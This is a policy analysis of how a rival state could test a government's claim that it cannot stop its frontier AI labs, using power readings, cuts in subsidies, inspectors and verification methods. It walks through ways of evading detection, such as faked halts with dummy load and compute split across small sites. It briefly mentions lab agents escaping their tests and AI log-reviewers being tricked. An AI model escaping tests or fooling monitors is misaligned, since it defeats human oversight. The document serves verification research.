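A government that only claims it cannot stop its labs could also fake a partial halt. It could run 200 MW of meaningless work for a few months, let its rival measure the total, then switch that work off and present the drop as a partial halt. At an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $7 million a month. Using frontier chips would be expensive because they could be earning money, but old chips or even electric heaters would produce the same heat. A rival should therefore measure sites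 before announcing what it will count as evidence, and give little credit for cuts to recently added load.

### 250,000 chips at one site or at 25

Power readings can also help a rival look for chips that a government has left off its register. Colossus 1 uses 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 250,000 missing chips in the earlier example would draw 375 MW, which would be very hard to hide at a single site. If the chips were spread evenly over 25 sites, each site would draw 15 MW.

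*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. Satellites should therefore be able to find all 25 sites, but they are unlikely to show which data centers contain AI chips. The paper estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10 MW. A country with many ordinary data centers could hide 25 more among them. If it used 38 or more sites instead, each would fall below 10 MW and satellites might miss them.

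Dispersal makes training slower. The table uses the earlier assumptions about chip speed and a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations.

| Number of sites | Power at each | Chips at each | Time for one site to finish the run alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 MW | 250,000 | 58 days |
| 5 | 75 MW | 50,000 | 289 days |
| 25 | 15 MW | 10,000 | About 4 years |
| 50 | 7.5 MW | 5,000 | About 8 years |

The scattered sites would have to work as one system to finish in 58 days. The data links between them would slow the work and give intelligence services something else to look for. If developers find better ways to train across distant sites, this protection against hidden training will weaken.

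Power draw also depends on the type of chip. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts for the computing power of one H100, while the Huawei chips at Horinger use about 2.1. A hidden stock equal to 250,000 H100s would therefore draw about 213 MW with the newer Nvidia chips and 525 MW with Huawei's. Split evenly across 25 sites, that is 8.5 MW or 21 MW per site. A Chinese project that relied on domestic chips would therefore be easier to find than one that used smuggled American chips.

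Public maps of data centers would not rule out such a project. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%, and says that sites below 100 MW are harder to find. An intelligence service can do better by combining satellite images with utility bills, equipment orders and informants. Before it concludes that a small site is not part of such a project, it should ask whether the power company would have told it if the site were.

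### Which sites go dark

If a government is willing to halt its labs but cannot, a rival should see a difference between the sites the government controls and those it does not. The government would switch off frontier training at national laboratories and state-owned companies, while firms that defied it would keep their own sites running. Total electricity use at the country's AI data centers can hide this difference.

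| | At the start | A year later, sincere government | A year later, pretending government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites the government controls | 1,000 MW | 200 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Sites of defiant private labs | 4,000 MW | 4,800 MW | 4,000 MW |
| National total | 5,000 MW | 5,000 MW | 5,000 MW |

The sincere government cut its own electricity use by 800 MW, and its private labs happened to increase theirs by the same amount. The pretending government did nothing, and its labs' use stayed flat because their new turbines arrived late. A rival that looked only at total electricity use would see no difference between the two.

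Electricity use and heat can also mislead a rival, because a ministry might stop training and use the freed chips to run models for hospitals. Its data center would still draw power and give off heat even though it had complied. The government could avoid this confusion by leaving the chips off for a few weeks before putting them to other work. A sincere government would give up only a little public service during that time, while one whose state laboratories were secretly training models would lose training time it wanted to keep.

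A government that is only pretending could also shut down its own sites and give their chips to a private lab, so the rival has to check where the work might have gone. If power use falls by 100 MW at a state laboratory in March and rises by about the same amount at a nearby private site in April, the work may have moved there. The rival can also compare the date of an official order with the date a site shut down. A site that closes the day after an order is better evidence of control than one that winds down over a year.

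Some labs depend less on the grid than others, so a government can do less to stop them by refusing them electricity. Colossus 2 draws on gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. But turbines need air permits, which officials can enforce without a law on AI. An aerial photograph taken on 31 March 2025 showed 35 turbines at Colossus 1, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and an October image showed 12. A government that says it has no power over a lab should be able to explain how it has used permits like these.

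A shortage of electricity can also slow labs when nobody in government is trying to halt them. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026 for reasons other than halting AI labs. A rival might mistake the drop in new connections for the start of a halt, but a pause on approvals leaves sites that already have power running and treats training clusters like any other large user in the queue. The pause is therefore poor evidence that a government fears AI, though it does show that officials can delay new data centers. If the US government later said that nobody in the country had such power, a rival could point to Texas, and the government could fairly reply that the power belonged to a state.

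### The labs' own pauses as a test

The best way to learn what a halt looks like from outside would be to measure one whose dates are known. American labs provided several candidates in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause, which covered other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models.

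No outside measurement of electricity use or heat during these pauses seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Gauld and colleagues' readings at Colossus 2 stop in mid-August, before OpenAI's announcement. The readings peaked that month, but the site has three users and had been adding turbines, so the peak cannot show whether Anthropic had paused anything.

SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite has photographed a data center in Abilene, Texas, the city where OpenAI has its 824 MW Stargate site. If SatVu's archive holds enough images of the Stargate site, an analyst could still compare its heat before and during each pause with the heat of similar sites that no paused lab was using, which would help to remove the effects of weather. OpenAI's September pause is the most promising case because it covered some inference as well as training.

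If a data center cooled noticeably during a company's pause in AI work, rivals would have a rough idea of what to expect from a real halt. If its heat stayed the same, probably because other work had filled the gap, rivals would know not to treat a hot site as proof that a lab was defying a halt. Either result would depend on the companies' word that they had paused. The evidence would also come from partial pauses at companies that meant to resume, while a government-ordered halt might last long enough for owners to switch off whole buildings.

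### Can rivals observe AI progress at all?

A rival might learn little about how dangerous a project is, even from accurate power readings. Jason Ross Arnold made this argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which criticizes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the scheme of mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues described. The scheme requires each power to see when the other is getting close to superintelligence, and Arnold doubted that either could.

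He gave four reasons. First, chips and data centers are imperfect measures of progress, because a better algorithm can achieve the same result with less hardware. This is why DeepSeek-R1 surprised American policymakers in January 2025. Second, progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. Third, development takes place at many labs, including at least a dozen in the United States, and some labs work at several sites. Fourth, spying can itself cause a crisis, because it is hard to tell whether a government is monitoring a project or stealing it. A mistake in either direction could be disastrous. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack.

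Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their deterrence scheme. They argued that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. They were most worried about AI systems doing AI research without human help, but expected this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. They also thought the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, which would improve visibility over time.

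Wildeford and Delaney were less confident in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They warned that underground sites and distributed computing could conceal a project. A defender of the scheme replied in a comment on the article that states could agree to keep their computing centralised so rivals could still see it.

The dispersal figures suggest that each side is right, but about projects of different sizes. A single 375 MW site would be hard to hide, whereas the same load spread across 25 sites of 15 MW might escape notice for some time. Detection also depends on how long a project takes. Two-week averages of turbine exhaust can help reveal a project that takes a year, but not one that takes days.

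Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest example also has a weakness, because a building full of automated AI researchers could look the same from above as one where models answer customers' questions. AI systems that carry out research are already trained, so much of their electricity goes to inference. Even if a government halted every large training run and its rival confirmed this, the labs could still be using the same chips to design the next model.

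To test a government's claim that it cannot stop its AI labs, a rival needs less information than Arnold's critique requires. The rival has to learn whether the government switched off the sites it controls and used its powers over electricity against the others, but does not have to measure how close a lab is to superintelligence. The government's actions involve known buildings and public permits, which outsiders can observe much more easily than a new algorithm.

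## Giving up revenue, contracts and a technological lead

A government that has no power to shut down a private lab can still stop helping it. Governments buy from frontier labs, subsidise their computing, lease them land, speed up their permits and promote their products abroad. When a government says it wants to stop its labs but cannot, a rival can ask which of these forms of help it has withdrawn.

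### Who pays for restraint

Restraining AI labs can cost firms money, cost the state something it was buying or building, and cost the leader support at home.

| Who loses | Example | Power the government needs | Why the loss can mislead a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | A lab's market value halves | Usually power over the labs | Markets also fall for other reasons |
| The state | A ministry cancels its contract with a lab | Control of its own money and property | The lab may hardly notice |
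| The leader | Donors who own AI shares desert a president | None | Restraint may win more votes than it loses |

Firms' losses are easy to measure, but it is hard to tell what caused them. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq 100 fell by 6.4%, and investors who had valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion began to talk of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That drop of about $200 billion happened without any halt to AI development. A rival also learns little when a government fails to impose such losses, because a government with no power over its labs could not impose them.

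A leader's political losses are hard to estimate. A president in a final term has less to fear from donors, and one whose voters dislike AI might gain by opposing it. Some support could come from inside the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development.

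Withdrawing state support is the best test of the three, because a government that is willing but unable to stop its labs can still do it. A minister who cannot forbid a training run can decline to renew a contract with the lab. There is also little doubt about who did it, since an official has to sign the cancellation. It may also correct a rival's mistaken belief that the lab is an arm of the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company that built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A rival that thinks this way is unlikely to believe that a government cannot control a lab it is paying.

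Suppose a rival publicly asks a government to end its support for frontier labs, and starts out 30% confident that the government is sincere. The table shows 100 hypothetical sincere governments and 100 pretending ones. More of them cancel contracts than in the earlier example because the rival has asked them to.

| Response | Sincere | Pretending | Likelihood ratio | Rival's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
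| Ends all the support it lawfully can | 60 | 10 | 6 | 72% |
| Ends only its contracts | 30 | 30 | 1 | 30% |
| Ends nothing | 10 | 60 | 0.17 | 7% |

With these illustrative figures, a government that gives up nothing badly weakens its claim that it cannot stop its labs, because it could have done more. Ending only the contracts earns it no extra trust, because a government that was only pretending might make the same small concession.

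The law limits even a government's control over its own support. The American government can normally terminate federal contracts for its own convenience, but a signed lease may bind it for decades. A legislature may have ordered ministers to pay a subsidy, and officials usually need a lawful reason to refuse a permit. A rival should therefore look most closely at new support, because a sincere government might have to honour an old lease but does not have to offer the lab a second site.

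### What Washington and Beijing provide

The best-documented American support is a set of awards that the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced on 14 July 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI could each receive up to $200 million to develop AI agents for military work. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that OpenAI's award had come a month earlier, and that the awards would be paid in full only if the Pentagon exercised all its options.

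The $200 million award is small for the largest labs. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so the full award equals roughly 26 hours of sales. Cancelling it would be some evidence of what the government wanted but would barely slow the lab.

Land and permits may matter more. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, for private AI data centers. The same month Trump signed one executive order to speed up permits for data centers and another to promote exports of American AI systems. A president can revoke such orders without Congress, so one who said Congress would not let him stop the labs would have to explain why these orders were still in force.

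In China much of the support comes from cities. In the summer of 2025, Shanghai announced that it would issue 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of vouchers for renting computing power. At an illustrative $2 an hour per H100, that would rent about 4,800 H100s for a year. If training achieves 40% of a chip's top speed, as assumed earlier, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in that time, which is 15 times what DeepSeek-R1 took but about an eighth of a frontier training run in 2025. Vouchers on this scale could matter to a small, efficient lab, though Shanghai planned to spread them among many firms.

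The national government supports AI too. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption in important fields by 2027. Beijing could spread AI through factories and hospitals while halting training, because existing models could do much of the work. If Beijing said it could not stop its labs, a rival could ask it to tell cities to exclude frontier training from their vouchers. Chinese mayors depend on the central leadership for promotion, so Beijing could not easily claim that they would ignore the instruction.

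The distinction between support for training and support for use also matters in the United States. The Pentagon's awards pay mainly for using AI. A sincere government could keep using existing models but require in each new contract that the supplier not train a larger one. This would take no new power over private companies, because a buyer can choose its terms. Labs that earn little from the state might refuse, but the government would have used the influence it had.

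### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Washington has already barred a frontier lab, Anthropic, from its military supply chain over a contract term. In the dispute described earlier, Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon imposed the ban on 3 March under two separate laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

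Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article relaying Al Jazeera and Reuters, reports that the decision led to the cancellation of Anthropic's military contracts. The company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has established that figure.

Judge Lin struck down one designation in August, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Under that law a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, and the court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic's Claude models might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

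Washington cut off Anthropic, one of its leading labs, for reasons unrelated to stopping AI development. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court found that the company was excluded for refusing a particular contract term. Lin's finding of retaliation does not suggest a wish for restraint either. A rival should therefore not treat this exclusion as a sign that Washington is willing to restrain its labs.

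The dispute is much better evidence of what Washington can do. The Pentagon gave up a tool that was already running in classified systems and gave its staff a 30 September deadline to end all work involving Anthropic. A government that will do this over one contract clause could also do it over a clause that limits training. A later administration might argue that a lab whose agents escape from their tests is a supply-chain risk under the law the appeals court read so broadly. That argument is uncertain, because the judges were considering a different danger and the full court may still take the case.

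Losing the Pentagon's business did not visibly slow Anthropic. Its revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, and in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. It might have grown faster without the ban. But the case suggests that a lab with thousands of private customers can survive the loss of military contracts, so a rival should not expect a government to halt such a lab by cancelling them.

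### The money that a halt would put at risk

Labs under a halt could keep selling their existing models, but the halt would threaten the growth that investors have paid for. The figures below for Anthropic's revenue and commitments come from its filing with the American securities regulator, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The figures for OpenAI are less certain.

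| Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's spending commitments | About $895.4 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's market value, 19 November 2026 | About $1.3 trillion | Closing share price |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | One unnamed person |
| OpenAI's operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | One unnamed person |

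The OpenAI revenue figure comes from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), and the loss comes from *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites The Information. Recent growth is also in doubt. In October, unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current sales pace projected over a year, was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of December. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that annualised revenue had not risen in two months.

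Anthropic's spending commitments could make a halt expensive even if no customer left. Those commitments, almost all for computing, equal roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace of about $68 billion a year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that many of these costs are fixed while its income depends on usage, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. A lab that stopped training would need fewer chips, but its suppliers might not release it from its contracts. The losses would then spread to cloud companies, chipmakers and lenders.

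The losses would reach ordinary savers too. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of the country's wealth is in those shares. A sincere American government would therefore face an enormous c, the cost that any government bears, and might hesitate to impose a halt even if it had no hidden wish for AI dominance. The rival can ask it to start with a less costly step, such as withdrawing the offer of federal land.

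A lab's large reported loss may not reflect a real sacrifice, but a government could quote it to exaggerate the damage from a new restriction. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it came from changes in the accounting value of its convertible notes and similar items. Its operations lost only $567 million in the third quarter.

Investors also have less say than the size of their investment suggests. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Anthropic's legal form also requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. If an American government said that Anthropic's shareholders would never accept a slower pace, a rival could reply that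 the founders have most of the votes and that one of them, Amodei, has publicly called for a slower pace.

### China's action against its technology companies

Beijing has shown that it can restrain very large companies and bear the loss. Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma founded, was due to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion, then a record, and valued the company at more than $300 billion. Two days before the sale, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing after regulators summoned Ma and his executives. Ma had criticised financial regulation in a speech less than two weeks earlier.

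In April 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba, Ma's online shopping group, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). On 30 June the ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York. Within days the internet regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later, and the regulator fined it about $1.2 billion. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry.

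By common estimates, Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, and Alibaba's shares fell by roughly three-quarters between October 2020 and their low in 2022. Beijing's regulatory crackdown caused only part of this. Pandemic lockdowns, a property slump, rising American interest rates and the threat that American exchanges would expel Chinese companies also pushed prices down. But officials could see the losses mounting in 2021 and continued the crackdown anyway.

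This history would be strong evidence against a Chinese claim that law or politics prevents the government from stopping its labs. Regulators stopped the world's largest share sale at two days' notice, and no court or parliament blocked them. The history would be weaker evidence against a claim that the government lacks the practical means. Anyone can check whether an app has disappeared from a store, but officials need technical staff and access to the chips to find out whether a lab has stopped training.

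The campaign is also poor evidence that Beijing would accept losses to restrain AI. Officials worried about Ant's lending risks, Didi's data on Chinese roads and passengers, unfair competition, and tycoons who seemed too independent of the Communist Party. None of these concerns would lead them to halt frontier training, and they kept treating AI as a national priority throughout the campaign. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek.

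Much of the loss also fell on people whom the leadership had little reason to protect, such as foreign shareholders and billionaires whose influence it wanted to reduce. Its willingness to accept that loss is weak evidence that it would accept a halt in AI, which would hurt the companies it hopes will free China from American technology.

### How a pretender could soften the loss

A government that is pretending can choose which labs lose money. It might cancel contracts with a lab whose owner funds the opposition and give the work to a lab whose owner is a friend. The rival would see a company take a genuine loss, but the country's AI development would continue at the same speed. To detect this, the rival can add up the support that all the labs receive and compare the friendly labs with the unfriendly ones. The Pentagon's designation named Anthropic but not OpenAI, Google or xAI, the other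 three companies that had received the 2025 awards. If fear of AI had been the motive, one would expect Washington to have cut them off as well.

A government can also secretly compensate labs for their losses. A ministry could end a public contract worth $200 million and replace it with a classified one, or ask a state bank to lend to the lab on easy terms. Now that Anthropic is listed, its accounts offer only limited protection against this. American listed companies generally have to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of their revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $1.7 billion a quarter, based on its third-quarter figures. A secret payment of the usual size would therefore pass unnoticed. A lab that keeps hiring and ordering chips after losing its largest source of support deserves a closer look, though private investors may have replaced that support.

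A government may withdraw support that a lab no longer needs. For example, the government could publicly abolish fast-track permits for data centers once the lab's data center is running. To find out whether the lab still needed the permits, the rival should check whether the lab had applications pending when the government closed the scheme.

The power shift problem described earlier applies here too, because a government may be giving up little compared with what it could gain. Losing half a billion dollars in cancelled contracts would be trivial next to a technological lead that could decide the balance of power for the next century.

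### Losses that slow the work

If a government that only pretends it cannot stop its AI labs withdraws cheap land or subsidised computing from them, it loses AI progress as well as the jobs or services that any government would lose. That loss of progress grows with the value of a technological lead, whereas a fixed payment does not.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government falsely claims it cannot stop its AI labs. It thinks they have a 50% chance of winning a decisive lead, and that ending all state support would cut this to 40%.

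| Value of a decisive lead | Cost of a fixed payment | Expected loss from slower labs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

If the lead is worth only 200, the payment is the harder test, but if it is worth 10,000, the payment is negligible and the slowdown is an enormous loss. The objection that losses look small beside the prize is therefore right about money but wrong about support that the labs depend on, because the loss from slowing them down grows with the value of the lead.

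If the rival would otherwise impose only tariffs worth 100, a pretender that values the lead at more than 1,000 will keep its labs supplied and accept the tariffs. As before, a threat of sabotage would make the test unreliable, because the pretender might then accept the slowdown to protect its labs.

The strength of a cancelled subsidy as evidence therefore depends on how much the lab relies on the state. Anthropic's growth after losing the Pentagon as a customer suggests that the leading American labs rely on the state very little for revenue. They rely on it more for places to build and permission to connect to the grid. A young Chinese lab that rents its chips with city vouchers, or a European one that trains on a public supercomputer, might have to stop within weeks of losing state help. Cancelling a subsidy would therefore be much stronger evidence from their governments than from Washington.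 A rival should find out who pays for a lab's next training run before deciding what to ask its government to give up.

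## Admitting inspectors and accepting outside help

A lab that loses its government's support can carry on with private money. If the government says it can't stop the lab, a rival can test that claim by offering whatever the government says it lacks. A government that really wants to stop the lab should welcome the help. One that is only pretending would lose its excuse by accepting, because it would then have to use the help or explain why it hadn't.

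The offer has to match the excuse.

| What the government says it lacks | What the rival can offer | What a pretender loses by accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against a lab | Records of a forbidden training run, in a form that a court would accept | The claim that it did not know |
| Engineers who can recognise a forbidden run | Inspectors who work alongside its own officials | Its labs' privacy |
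| Control over chips that its labs rent abroad | Joint pressure on the host countries to cut the labs off | The labs' foreign compute |
| Votes for a law | A matching halt on the rival's own labs | The argument that a halt would be one-sided |

Legislative votes are the hardest kind of help for a rival to supply. Legislators who oppose a halt because they fear the rival would race ahead may support one that binds both countries, but those who simply want more AI will not.

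A government can easily announce that it accepts help, so the rival should watch what the government does with that help. The table gives illustrative figures for 100 sincere and 100 pretending governments. The rival again starts out 30% confident that the government is sincere.

| Response to the offer | Sincere | Pretending | Likelihood ratio | Rival's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts, then uses the help against a lab | 50 | 4 | 12.5 | 84% |
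| Accepts, then stalls | 20 | 36 | 0.56 | 19% |
| Refuses | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 18% |

On the day of the announcement, the rival cannot yet tell whether the government will use the inspectors' findings or stall, so it should raise its estimate that the government is sincere only to 43%. With these figures, a government that admits inspectors and then ignores their findings ends up looking about as insincere as one that kept them out.

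A government may also lack the legal power to admit inspectors to a private lab. The United States has addressed this at chemical plants, where officials can ask a judge for a warrant if the owner turns foreign inspectors away. Until a similar law covers AI, a government can open its own laboratories to inspectors, write access into state contracts, and ask the companies for their consent. The companies might agree, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' July 2026 call for an international effort to pace automated AI development, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026). Supporting such an effort is a much smaller step than admitting Chinese inspectors, but the US government could not claim that the labs had refused until it had asked them.

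### What inspectors inside a lab would see

Choussat and Khoja propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier labs in each other's countries. They would have read-only access to company communications, work logs, code and records of chip use, roughly what a company's head of information security sees. They could also walk through data centers and question employees. The idea came from Dan Hendrycks, a proponent of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

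Choussat and Khoja report that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of every experiment, so giving inspectors access might take little more than new permissions. The inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each one is for. That could expose automated AI research, which looks the same as customer service in satellite images.

Inspectors might struggle to spot forbidden training runs at a lab determined to cheat, so Choussat and Khoja seem too optimistic in thinking the task might be "largely trivial." The lab's staff could discuss forbidden work in person to keep it out of the logs. The logs would also be too long for people to read, so inspectors would need AI systems to search them, perhaps including the company's own. Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that somebody would have to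 check that these systems reviewed the right code every time and that nobody had tricked them.

If a rival doubts a government's claim that it cannot stop a lab, the most useful records to inspect may be the lab's correspondence with that government. It might include a warning that the lab ignored, which would support the claim, or a ministry's promise to find the lab more electricity, which would undermine it. By admitting inspectors, a government that is pretending would therefore risk revealing its support for the lab, not just a training run that the rival probably knew about already. A careful official would encourage the lab only in conversation, so incriminating emails are stronger evidence than the absence of them.

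### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Whole-lab inspection relies on people. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing. The table matches the three names with mechanisms from other work, so its details do not come from this paper.

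| Approach | Example of what it checks | What stays hidden | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based: auditors, interviews, whistleblowers | Whether staff are doing forbidden work, and on whose orders | Whatever loyal staff conceal | Usable now, with many precedents |
| Proof-based: mathematical proofs and repeated calculations | Whether a declared run used the declared code and data | The code and data themselves, by design, and any undeclared run | Early; full proofs cost too much for large models |
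| Infrastructure-based: devices in or beside the chips | Whether a cluster's activity matches its owner's account | Clusters without the devices | Some parts exist, but a state could probably defeat them |

Resident auditors already have a precedent in nuclear power. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. People can also check what a company reports about itself, which matters because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

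Proof-based methods address the fear of giving secrets away. As Lawfare describes them, one side runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result, along with a way to confirm that the right program and data were used. A lab could in theory prove that a run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. But Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, say that zero-knowledge proofs, the purest form of this idea, still take too much computing for all but narrow uses. It takes less computing to repeat a random sample of the lab's calculations on a sealed computer that both sides trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes this its main plan and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature.

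The sampling works only if the inspectors know that the lab has handed over complete records. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, could record what a cluster did, and power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that states could get around such devices until researchers make substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computations in 2025, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

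Older methods, such as interviews, are enough for a rival to test a government's claim that it cannot stop its labs. An auditor who asks a lab's lawyers about a minister's orders might find out within a day whether the minister tried to prevent a training run, which a proof that the run used 10^25 operations cannot show.

### Why a secret project is hard to rule out

Inspectors can examine a lab that a government has declared, but to show that the government has no other labs, they have to search for something that may not exist. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, because a state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but no demonstration can prove that it lacks one.

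*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into parts. For declared uses of compute, inspectors check that the owner's account is true and that the activity follows the rules. They must also establish that the declared data centers are doing nothing else and that there are no hidden ones. A cheat needs to beat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheating at declared sites but only 18% of hidden projects, the system will catch a sensible cheat about 18% of the time.

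That 18% could easily arise in practice. Suppose a country has 200 buildings that could hold a secret project, and inspectors can visit 40 of them, chosen at random. If they have a 90% chance of recognising the project when they visit the right building, their overall chance of finding it is 18%. A rival that was 50% sure of a secret project should still be 45% sure after 40 visits that found nothing. If spies had first narrowed the search to 50 buildings, the same 40 visits would have had a 72% chance of finding the project, and a rival that found nothing should be only 22% sure. The rival's own intelligence can therefore matter more than the number of visits.

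Chip records can limit how much computing power is unaccounted for. Harack and colleagues recommend such accounting because any chip inspectors can trace to a declared use is unavailable for a secret one. But the records cannot rule out small research projects. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

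A government that says it cannot stop its labs is also making a negative claim, that it has no power it could use. It can show the rival its laws and even its prosecutions, but Harack and colleagues observe that it would have great difficulty showing that it was not secretly acting against those laws.

Whistleblowers can help a rival check for secret labs and secret orders, because an engineer may know about the first and an official about the second. Scher suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum that extends to a whistleblower's family. His model is an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Letting an international body run such a channel for its AI labs could expose a government that is only pretending it can't stop them. A government with nothing to hide would risk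 little, though it might still worry that its rival would use the channel to recruit spies.

Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request such a visit, called a challenge inspection, anywhere in another member's territory, but Scher notes that no country has ever done so. A rival should therefore not assume that a right to inspect will lead to any inspections.

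### Iraq, South Africa and Libya

In 2002 and 2003 Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons but failed to convince the United States of this. In November 2002 the UN Security Council demanded a full declaration and immediate access to any site. Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages, and UN inspectors visited more than 400 sites in under four months, usually without delay. They found no active weapons programme, although they ordered Iraq to destroy missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. An American-led search then found only munitions left over from before 1991.

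Iraq's main problem was that it had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, without inspectors present and with few usable records. In early 2003 it was still digging up fragments of old bombs to show that they no longer worked. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors looking for chemical and biological weapons, praised the access but said Iraq had not answered questions about missing material. American officials took the gaps as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. A search that finds nothing will hardly change the mind of a rival that thinks a guilty government would hide its weapons too well for anyone to find.

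Iraq's past conduct had also made its openness hard to believe. Harack and colleagues cite research finding that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors of the 1990s because he feared they would learn about the security forces that protected him, and that foreign powers would use the information to attack his regime. He had this reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not he had weapons, but to outsiders the obstruction looked like an attempt to hide them.

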